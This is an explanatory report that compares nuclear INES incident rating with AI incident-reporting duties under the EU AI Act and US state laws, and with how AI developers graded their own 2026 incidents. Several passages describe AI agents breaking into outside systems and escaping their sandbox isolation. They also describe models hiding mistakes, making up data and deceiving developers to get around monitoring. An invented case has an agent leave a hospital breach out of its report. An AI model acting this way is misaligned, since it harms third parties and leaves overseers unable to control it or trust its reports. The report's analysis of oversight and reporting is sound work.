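The most useful account comes from ILK (2002), a committee of experts that advised three German states on nuclear safety. It relied on reports by the operator, the regulator and outside specialists rather than its own inquiry. The committee found that the test for judging the event had changed along the way. At first, the operator, the technical inspectors and the regulator all asked whether the boron actually in the tanks would have been enough to keep the plant safe. They asked only later whether the tanks met the operating manual. By that second test, three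 of the four systems counted as unavailable, which made the event level 2.

The lenient test had some basis. ILK accepts that there was always enough water to cool the core after a leak, and enough boron to keep the reactor shut down. The doubt was about certain accidents in which water with different amounts of boron might separate into layers and allow the chain reaction to restart. Later calculations ruled this out in some cases, and other calculations were still in progress in May 2002. The operator may therefore have been largely right about the physics, but it could not have known that when it decided to keep the reactor running. For that reason, ILK judged the decision not cautious enough.

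The manual was ambiguous because it required staff to treat a system as unavailable if it lacked "functionality" but did not define the word. ILK also notes that regulators in other countries often apply operating rules more strictly than the Germans did here, which suggests that some would have counted the tanks as unavailable from the start.

ILK does not accuse the operator of choosing the lenient test to avoid a shutdown, although that test did let the reactor keep generating electricity. Self-interest is hard to prove in cases like this because an honest engineer might have reached the same view. NEI Magazine reported that the operators had not told regulators about the low boron. By ILK's account, the regulator began with the operator's test when it did assess the event. This is more troubling than the operator's choice, because a second assessment adds little if it applies the same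 test.

The plant's owner, EnBW, forced out a senior executive. The committee, ILK, also cautioned that suspending people who make mistakes can stop an organisation from learning, because it treats an organisational problem as a personal one.

Other upgrades were more routine. A pipe burst at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant in 1998 was first rated level 1, according to an event report archived by the Laka Foundation. The regulator investigated in the last week of May and raised the event to level 2, citing a deficient safety culture and unjustified breaches of procedure. Raters may add a level for such failings, but no one did until the regulator investigated.

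In France, EDF notified ASN on 12 March 2001 of a flaw that could jam valves in 12 reactors at five plants. After a large leak, these valves must open so that pumps can reuse the escaped water once the first supply runs out. EDF provisionally rated the event level 1. Laka Foundation's *Risk of recirculation system valves becoming jammed in 5 NPPs* records that ASN raised the rating to level 2 on 27 April, less than seven weeks after the notification.

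The refuelling error at Dampierre took longer to re-rate because the higher level depended on new analysis. EDF's first study concluded that the consequences for workers would have been limited even if a chain reaction had begun, but ASN asked for more analysis. According to the event report kept by the Laka Foundation, EDF submitted further studies at the end of September 2001, which showed that the plant's instruments would not have detected the rise in power in time to warn the operators. EDF itself then proposed level 2, about half a year after the event. It deserves credit for that, but it might never have done the later studies if ASN had accepted the first one.

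A later fault at Kozloduy, which critics sometimes cite as a clear case of under-rating, is poor evidence about ratings because two accounts of it disagree even on the initial rating. On 1 March 2006, more than a third of one reactor's control rods failed to move when the plant needed to reduce power. TerraDaily's *Defects Found In Reactor At Controversial Bulgarian Nuclear Plant* reports that the plant's director rated the event level 1 that April. *Kozloduy NPP incident in 2006* (2011), from WL Central, a site that covers WikiLeaks, says the plant and the regulator started at level 0 and denied that the matter was serious until an outside nuclear expert went to the press. The expert's part in making the fault public is better established, since the director was answering the expert's criticism.

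### An event with no rating

On 18 June 1999, during an inspection at the Shika plant in Japan, staff operated valves wrongly and three of the reactor's 89 control rods slipped out of position. This set off an unplanned chain reaction that lasted 15 minutes. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. The company did not report the event, and it remained hidden for more than seven years.

The criticality at Shika 1 came to light through a review of power company records, not through nuclear safety checks. According to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*, officials had learned that power companies had mishandled data about hydroelectric dams. In November 2006 NISA ordered the operators of every type of power plant to check and correct their records. Shika was the most significant unreported safety event the review found, and it was rated INES level 2 in 2007.

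INES could do nothing about Shika until someone disclosed it, because the National Officer, the IAEA's advisory committee and the published criteria all depend on somebody at the plant first reporting an event. An under-rated event is at least on a list, where a regulator can question it. Shika came to light after NISA used its legal power over the companies to order a general search of old files. NISA was responding to a scandal in a different industry, so an earlier discovery would have needed luck or someone inside willing to speak.

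The chain reaction was easier to conceal because it left nothing to measure outside the plant. The level Shika finally received does not reflect the concealment. Philippsburg received the same level, although its problems became public within about two months.

### Statistical criticism of the scale

Some critics argue that INES levels would be unreliable even if every rater were honest and well informed, because the scale itself is flawed.

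In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale* (2011), published nine months after Fukushima, the British researcher David Smythe made three main complaints about INES: it has only whole-number levels and stops at 7, its designers built it for public relations rather than science, and it mixes up magnitude with intensity. Seismologists distinguish magnitude, the energy an earthquake releases, from intensity, the shaking and damage at a given place.

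Smythe proposed to measure magnitude alone, with the formula

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

where R is the amount of radioactive material released to the air outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Each tenfold increase in the release adds 1 to M. The factor of 20 keeps the results in roughly the same range as INES levels. A release of 500 terabecquerels, where INES level 5 begins, gives log₁₀(10,000), or exactly 4. The threshold for level 7 gives 6.

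The formula gives 6.9 for Fukushima on NISA's estimate, 7.1 on the commission's, and 8.0 for Chernobyl, using the figures that Japan published in April 2011. This shows a difference between the two accidents that is lost when INES rates both at level 7. Extending INES upwards in tenfold steps would have a similar effect. Level 8 would start at about 500,000 terabecquerels and level 9 at about 5 million, so Chernobyl would be at level 9 and Fukushima at 7 or 8, depending on the estimate.

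Smythe is right that the top of the scale groups together accidents with very different consequences. The IAEA more or less concedes this, since its 2014 guidance includes a prepared answer to the question of how two level 7 accidents can differ so much. A scale meant to inform the public should make that difference clear without a separate explanation.

Smythe is also right that the scale mixes different things. Windscale and Three Mile Island are both rated level 5, Windscale for a large release and Three Mile Island for melted fuel that stayed almost entirely inside the plant. But Smythe's formula discards too much. Any event that releases nothing outside the site would score 0, including Philippsburg, Shika and every other near miss. The formula also ignores releases to water, although contaminated water reached the sea at Fukushima. It would not have produced a faster rating there either,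 because it needs an estimate of the release, and NISA did not trust one until April.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compared INES level, radiation released and cost in dollars as measures of severity for 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Many of the accidents had no INES level, and the levels that existed did not match the costs well. Fukushima accounted for about 60% of all the damage in the data, and they calculated that it would have needed a level of about 11 to fit its cost. They concluded that INES was inconsistent and that a continuous scale based on measurable quantities might be better.

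The figure of 11 mostly shows that cost and INES measure different things. The cost of an accident depends on how many people live nearby, how much land the government evacuates and what the property is worth. The IAEA deliberately excluded such factors from INES, so a release gets the same level regardless of the wind direction or how well the authorities protect people. Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl but cost more in the paper's data, so no single number could rank the two worst accidents by both release and cost.

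Their finding about missing levels is harder to rebut. *Residual Risk*, a critical study of nuclear incidents published on a French anti-nuclear group's website, similarly charges that most countries give INES very incomplete information or none. This is difficult to check because the IAEA's public website lists only events reported in the past 12 months, and outsiders need permission from their country's National Officer to see older records. Researchers who want a long series have to build it from other sources, as Wheatley and colleagues did.

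*Residual Risk* also objects that a near miss may get only level 2, because the higher levels are mostly for events with radiological effects. This describes the scale's design fairly, although near misses can in fact be rated as high as level 3. The objection is a reason to read an event's level alongside its description, but it does not show that anyone applied the criteria wrongly.

### The replies to the critics

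The IAEA usually answers that INES is a tool for communication, not for comparing plants or countries, and that serious events are too rare for a meaningful comparison. This is a good answer to anyone who ranks countries by their INES counts.

This does not fully answer the charge of inconsistency. According to the same guidance, consistency is essential to public trust, and similar events at different facilities should get consistent messages. A communication tool fails if level 2 means different things in Germany and France. The critics have not shown that this happens often, because cost is the wrong measure. A fair test would give the same event descriptions to raters in several countries and compare the levels they chose.

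Defenders can also say that a revised level shows the system working. This is convincing for the two French events, which EDF reported itself. The ratings were provisional, and the regulator pressed until the level was right. At Kozloduy in 1998, the regulator corrected the level after an inquiry. The defence is weaker for Philippsburg, where the regulator at first shared the operator's view, and for Fukushima, where the rating stayed at 5 after modelling had indicated a 7. It does not apply to Shika, which had no rating to revise.

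Rating an event too high also does harm. The IAEA warns that the computer models used to estimate releases often use cautious assumptions, so a country that relies on the models without checking those assumptions may announce too high a level. It then has to lower the level, which damages trust as much as raising it would. Even a correct level can alarm people unduly. After Fukushima was raised to level 7, both METI and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan stressed that it had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl.

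These costs are real, but they don't justify reporting the lowest level that the evidence allows. A country that is unsure of the level can publish a range and explain its reasons, as the IAEA has recommended since 2014.

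## What the EU AI Act and American state laws leave to the developer's judgement

When a French or German nuclear operator rates an event too low, the regulator usually knows about the event anyway, because the duty to report it does not depend on its INES level. AI laws in the European Union and three American states make reporting depend on the developer's own classification. Each law defines a class of serious events that developers must report, and a developer that decides an event falls outside that class need not tell the authorities about it.

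Only some of these duties have practical effect in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Formally applies, but probably binds almost nobody until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies, and fines have been possible since 2 August 2026 |
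| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

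- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power or water supply
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must already have happened, so the definition leaves out near misses. The event at Forsmark, for example, would probably not qualify.

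Companies have also complained that much of the definition is vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Act does not say how bad harm must be to count as "serious", or how long a chain of events can be before an AI system no longer "indirectly" leads to the result.

### The duty on high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and ambulance dispatch, and some safety components of regulated products. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must report serious incidents to the national authority that polices products on sale.

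*Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The provider must report at most 15 days after it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. If somebody has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

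A provider may still be able to delay its report while it investigates, despite these outer limits. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so the provider can argue that it was not "aware" of one until it had some reason to suspect its system. The Act reduces the temptation to wait by letting providers send an incomplete report and finish it later. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

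The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and must immediately notify the European Commission. Article 73 does not require a provider to report an event that it has examined and judged not serious.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 73 has still formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

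Article 73 is in force, but its reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. It will therefore probably produce few or no compulsory reports before December 2027. Even after the rules apply, systems already on the market before the new dates will stay outside the high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

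The Commission's guidance on the article, which the Act required by 2 August 2025, is also late. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Providers therefore have only a draft for interpreting the definition's vaguest words.

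### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 matters more to the companies that build the most advanced AI. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

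Article 55 does not set a deadline in days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which companies can choose to sign. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Type of harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
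| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

If the incident is unresolved after the initial report, the company sends an interim report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

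The reporting deadlines seem to reflect urgency rather than severity. Damage to a power grid must be reported within two days and a death within ten, presumably because an authority may need to act on a failing grid within hours.

The category for cybersecurity breaches goes further than the Act's definition, which does not mention them. A signatory has promised to report a serious breach even if nobody has been hurt yet. A company that has not signed could argue that it only has to report a breach that led to one of the four listed harms.

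The Code has limited legal force. A company can use its adherence to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the AI Office may still find that a signatory broke the law. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still comply with Article 55 and find another way to show that they do.

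### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's enforcement role began in full on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not delay, as the trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported. The office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require changes or a recall. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

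The Omnibus gave the office separate powers over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These include most chatbots and agents sold by the model's developer, but not, for example, systems that help run critical infrastructure. The office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office will receive the serious incident reports on any high-risk systems in this group, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, and will forward the information to the national authority.

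The AI Office could use these powers to establish that a company should have reported an event, and penalise it for failing to report it. This makes the office better equipped than the IAEA, which cannot overrule a country's INES rating. But the office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it opens a formal investigation into an AI system. Those grounds usually come from the company's own report, which is missing in these cases. A complaint from a victim or a request from a national authority can take its place. The office then has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act.

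### The American definition

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
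- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

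The laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, as the European definition does. The fourth, deception, is the closest any of these statutes comes to covering a near miss. A developer must report that a model deceived it, even if it caught the deception in time, but only if it concludes that the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

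The deadlines and penalties differ between the states.

| State | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
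| Illinois | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois law starts on the same day (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a later date, in 2028, in its rules on safety frameworks and audits, but not in its section on incident reporting. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), could be read as delaying incident reports until 2028 as well.

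The wording of the deadlines affects how much discretion a developer has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event itself or discovering that it meets the legal definition. On the second reading, a slow internal review postpones the deadline. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't yet reached a conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the same test but lists the developer's own determination as an alternative starting point, and does not specify that the earlier date applies.

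All three states also require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not guard against slow classification. If a developer has lost control of a model that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone, the event may not meet the definition, in which case the 24-hour rule would not apply. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

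The penalties are small compared with the European ones. They apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For a company just above that threshold, a first penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### One event under each law

An invented case shows what the developer has to judge. In March 2027, a company's staff are using an AI agent, which runs on the company's own frontier model, for routine research. The agent enters a Belgian hospital's network without permission and disables the system that delivers laboratory results. The hospital restores the system after five hours and blames a faulty software update. A patient dies that evening. The agent leaves the hospital out of its summary for the staff.

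On day 3 the company's monitoring software flags unusual network traffic, but nobody reads the alert. On day 9 an engineer goes through the logs and recognises the hospital's address. The company contacts the hospital, which replies on day 14 that a patient died and that its doctors think the late results may have contributed. On day 25 the company's review committee decides that the company lost control of the model and that this caused a death.

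The company has signed the Code and sells its model in the EU and all three states. The table shows when its reports are due if it classifies the event this way.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing, because the agent is not a high-risk system | Never |
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | The engineer's discovery on day 9 | Day 14 |
| Code of Practice, death | The hospital's reply on day 14 | Day 24 |
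| Illinois | The hospital's reply on day 14 | Day 17 |
| New York | The hospital's reply, or arguably the committee's decision | Day 17 or day 28 |
| California | The hospital's reply, or arguably the committee's decision | Day 29 or day 40 |

The company could honestly have reached other conclusions, many of which would have led to no report in the United States. It has to make four kinds of judgement.

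| Judgement | Question in this case | Answer that favours reporting | Answer that favours silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | When did the company know? | On day 3, when its software raised an alert | On day 25, when the committee decided |
| Causation | Did the late results kill the patient? | The doctors think they may have contributed | The patient was already gravely ill |
| Seriousness | Was the disruption "serious and irreversible"? | A hospital worked without test results for five hours | The hospital restored everything the same day |
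| Category | Did the company lose control of the model? | The agent did something nobody had authorised | Staff could have stopped it at any moment |

**Awareness.** Under these laws, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns of it, so a company that monitors its models badly has more time than one that monitors them well. If nobody had read the logs on day 9, no deadline would have started. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. Article 73 is a little stricter, because the deadline can also run from when the organisation using the system learns of the incident.

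The company has the logs and the hospital has the medical records, so neither can judge the cause of death alone. The European rules make it easier to conclude that a report is due, because they accept an indirect causal link and a reasonable likelihood of one. The American category requires loss of control "causing" death or injury. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting deadline, but the company still has to decide how strongly the doctors' opinion supports that belief.

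The company has to judge how serious an event is. If it calls the disruption irreversible, the Code allows two days to report it. If not, the event may still be a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code allows five days, or it may fall into neither category. In the American laws, the hardest question of degree is whether an episode of deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". None of the three definitions explains how to measure the increase, so the company has to compare its own estimates of the model's risk before and after the event.

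The same behaviour can fall inside or outside a law depending on how the company describes it. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The agent's silence about the hospital counts only if it was deception rather than a poor summary. If the event had happened during a test, the company would also have to decide whether it had designed the test to provoke this behaviour. In Europe, the agent is not high-risk, because the company intended it for general research. If the company had sold the same agent for dispatching ambulances, a death the agent caused after December 2027 would be reportable under Article 73.

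As at Philippsburg, the choice of test can leave an incident unreported even if the company doesn't lie. Asking whether the company could have stopped the agent is a lenient test, and asking whether the agent exceeded its permissions is a stricter one. The American laws don't specify which test applies.

The Code would probably have covered this event as a cybersecurity breach, whatever the company thought about control or the cause of death. That category depends on what happened to the hospital's network, which is easier to establish than what the model was trying to do. But the company would still have had to decide that the breach was serious.

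### A threshold instead of a ladder

INES has a level for even the most minor events, while the AI laws set a reporting threshold, so a small error of judgement near that threshold has a much larger effect. A nuclear operator that slightly underestimates an event may propose a level that is one too low, which the regulator can correct, but an AI developer that makes the same error may file no report at all.

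Nuclear reporting has thresholds too, both within France and for countries reporting to the IAEA. But the French threshold takes account of potential harm, so the regulator learns of many events in which nobody was hurt and can see which ones the operator underestimated. Most of the AI thresholds apply only after somebody has been harmed.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. An AI developer may see an enormous number of minor malfunctions, and a small state office that received reports of them all could miss the few that mattered. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A clear threshold is easier to enforce in court than a duty to report anything of interest. But these reasons are weaker when the thresholds are unclear, and which side of them a developer falls on can depend on how it answers a disputed question.

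The laws do give developers some reasons to report in doubtful cases. A developer in any of the three states can amend its report later, so it does not have to wait for certainty as the Japanese regulator did at Fukushima. The Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A company that wrongly decides not to report cannot be sure that good faith will protect it. New York's law excuses false public statements about catastrophic risk if they were honest and reasonable, but has no such exception for a failure to report.

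Outsiders can correct some mistakes. All three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, although officials are required to review only those reports that come from developers. The hospital in the invented case could have reported the incident if it had known that an AI agent was responsible, but it blamed a software update until the company contacted it.

Illinois will add another check in 2028, when large developers must start hiring an independent auditor every year. The enacted text requires the audit to cover compliance only with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole law. Incident reporting is in a different section. The auditor could check whether a company follows its published procedure for identifying incidents, but would not necessarily re-examine the events that the company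 decided not to report.

A developer that reports a critical safety incident must explain why it qualifies, much as a National Officer gives the reasons for an INES level. If a developer decides that an event does not qualify, it does not have to file its reasons. The states also receive no list of such events, so an official who wanted to check the developer's judgement would not know which events to ask about.

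## How AI developers graded their own incidents in 2026

In 2026 the largest AI developers repeatedly had to decide whether an event was serious enough to report, mostly after agents had entered other people's computer systems. They graded some events with phrases, such as "warning shot" or "significantly less severe", and others only by deciding whether to file a report. None of the grades they announced was a number on a scale like INES.

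| Case | Who noticed | Who graded it | When others learned of it | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents broke into the platform's servers in July | Hugging Face, which went public on 16 July; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | OpenAI, as a "warning shot" | OpenAI told the victim and the public by 21 July, and the EU's AI Office by 8 September | In August OpenAI disclosed signs that its staff had seen in May |
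| German wiki: OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant site | Unclear, but OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks | OpenAI, as misalignment and not a security incident | The public knew by early September; OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office | OpenAI promised to publish reporting standards |
| RubyGems: OpenAI's agents used, and may have tried to attack, a software registry in May | Outside researchers | OpenAI, as harmless tasks | The researchers told the public on 11 September; the AI Office had no formal report a week later | None; the facts are in dispute |
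| Medicare portal: an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government site | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach; the public knew by 23 September | OpenAI apologised for the delay |
| Anthropic's tests: four models broke into outside systems | Anthropic, in a search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | Anthropic, at first as close to operational failures | Anthropic announced three cases on 30 July and the fourth, from January, on 9 September | Anthropic added the fourth case and withdrew its first explanation |
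| Gemini: Google's model broke into three companies during an outside lab's test | Unclear | Google | Google told the public after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked | None reported |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to tests of how well the company's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release.

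In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

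OpenAI publicly admitted the incident only two days after its own alert, but its staff had seen the first signs almost eight weeks earlier. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened those eight weeks. Nothing the team saw in May would have met a legal definition of a serious incident, because the agents hadn't yet harmed anyone outside the company.

A nuclear rater could still have graded the May event, because two layers of protection had stopped working, the agents' isolation from the internet and their isolation from one another. If OpenAI had recorded this as a near miss somewhere the managers of the July outage had to check, those managers might have kept the tests switched off. OpenAI instead treated the event as a fault in one service. It repaired the fault, but the agents that had caused it went back to work.

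*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by Zhang Ying of Internet Law Review on the Chinese site Huxiu, is harsher. It reports that OpenAI's team noticed the odd communications in May and let training continue, which entrenched the behaviour in the model. Zhang accuses the company of avoiding the subject of its own safety culture and concludes that self-review cannot replace legal accountability. OpenAI has conceded some of this. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because security controls were not good enough and models improved faster than the company had expected.

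### Three OpenAI cases that took different routes

OpenAI classed the agents' 18,000 posts on the German wiki as misalignment, its term for models that fail to follow human values and safety goals, and considered them similar to examples it had already shared. By contrast, it had treated Hugging Face as a security incident and followed the usual procedures for a hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls the distinction real because only Hugging Face's security was breached.

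The label also affected how quickly outsiders heard about the event. Companies have well-rehearsed procedures for warning the victim of a hack, but a research finding can wait until somebody writes it up. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

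OpenAI and independent security researchers disagree about what OpenAI's agents did on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The researchers published an account in which the agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI under-rated the event if the researchers are right, but its own account leaves almost nothing to rate. Comparing the agents' logs with the registry's records could probably settle the matter, but no public authority has announced that it has done so.

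OpenAI itself discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported the breach a month later by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended. Nuclear authorities use provisional ratings to avoid this delay.

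### Google and Meta

Google's case resembles the Australian one, except that the delay was in telling the public rather than the government. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Confirming a newspaper's story is a weak form of disclosure because it depends on a reporter knowing what to ask.

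Meta's Muse Spark also broke into outside systems during testing, according to Huxiu. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems. The argument about reporting duties has so far focused much less on Google and Meta than on OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave their critics more material by publishing long accounts of their own failures.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

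On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published rules for deciding which cases to make public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is a voluntary policy, and the company released six reports alongside it. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

- A case that is "ready for disclosure" should be public within six business days.
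- A case that needs a minor investigation should be public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer, and the framework sets no fixed limit.

If the period began on Wednesday 16 September, the two targets would fall on Thursday 24 September and Friday 2 October. That is quick for a public announcement, given that California allows 15 days for a report to a state office.

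But the slow track, which has no deadline, is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare portal incidents all involved third parties, so OpenAI could have put each of them on that track. The targets are therefore strictest for events that stay inside the company, where a delay does the least harm. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before a long investigation ends, but it does not promise to, and it may delay the details to meet security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations.

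Some of that delay is sensible. If OpenAI described a weakness in another company's systems before that company had fixed it, somebody else could use it. This justifies keeping details from the public for a while, but not from the company affected. The six-day and 12-day targets are for publication, not for warning victims.

OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose a case, but whose colleagues overrule them, can appeal to senior leadership, so the dispute stays inside the company. In Britain, the person with the final say on a nuclear rating works for the regulator. Appealing to senior leadership helps when a cautious middle manager is blocking disclosure. It would have helped less in the German wiki case, if Reuters was right that the leadership itself was keeping the matter quiet.

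Nuclear authorities would recognise some of the framework's features as good practice. Any employee can raise a case, which fits the IAEA's view that the person who notices an event should report it first and leave the rating until later. OpenAI also says it will lean towards disclosure when unsure how much an incident matters, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common standard.

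Constantin (2026) notes in *Not solved* that the first six reports under the framework all involve unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model in training added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model researching company earnings used a leaked access key, failed to find the figures and made them up. Other models put files on public hosting sites, or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. Most of these incidents were near misses. No law required OpenAI to disclose them, and publishing them helps outside researchers.

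OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. Both statements can be true if OpenAI didn't notice the October events until March or later. In that case, at least four months passed before anyone could flag them, and a target of six business days would make little difference after such a long delay.

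### How OpenAI decides what the law requires

OpenAI has a second procedure for events that it may have a legal duty to report. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI learns of possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

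Staff then follow the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. They decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams establish its cause, scope and effects. The company also assesses whether any law requires it to report the incident, or whether it would be wise to contact someone outside anyway. If it decides the incident is reportable, it sends the relevant findings to the authorities by the deadline.

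OpenAI makes all of these decisions itself. The framework's section on incidents leaves the severity levels and the criteria for assigning them to the internal plan. An outsider therefore cannot repeat the rating, whereas a reader of the INES manual could repeat a nuclear operator's rating if the operator released the facts. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which may also be reportable, so whoever first classifies an event may be choosing which rules apply.

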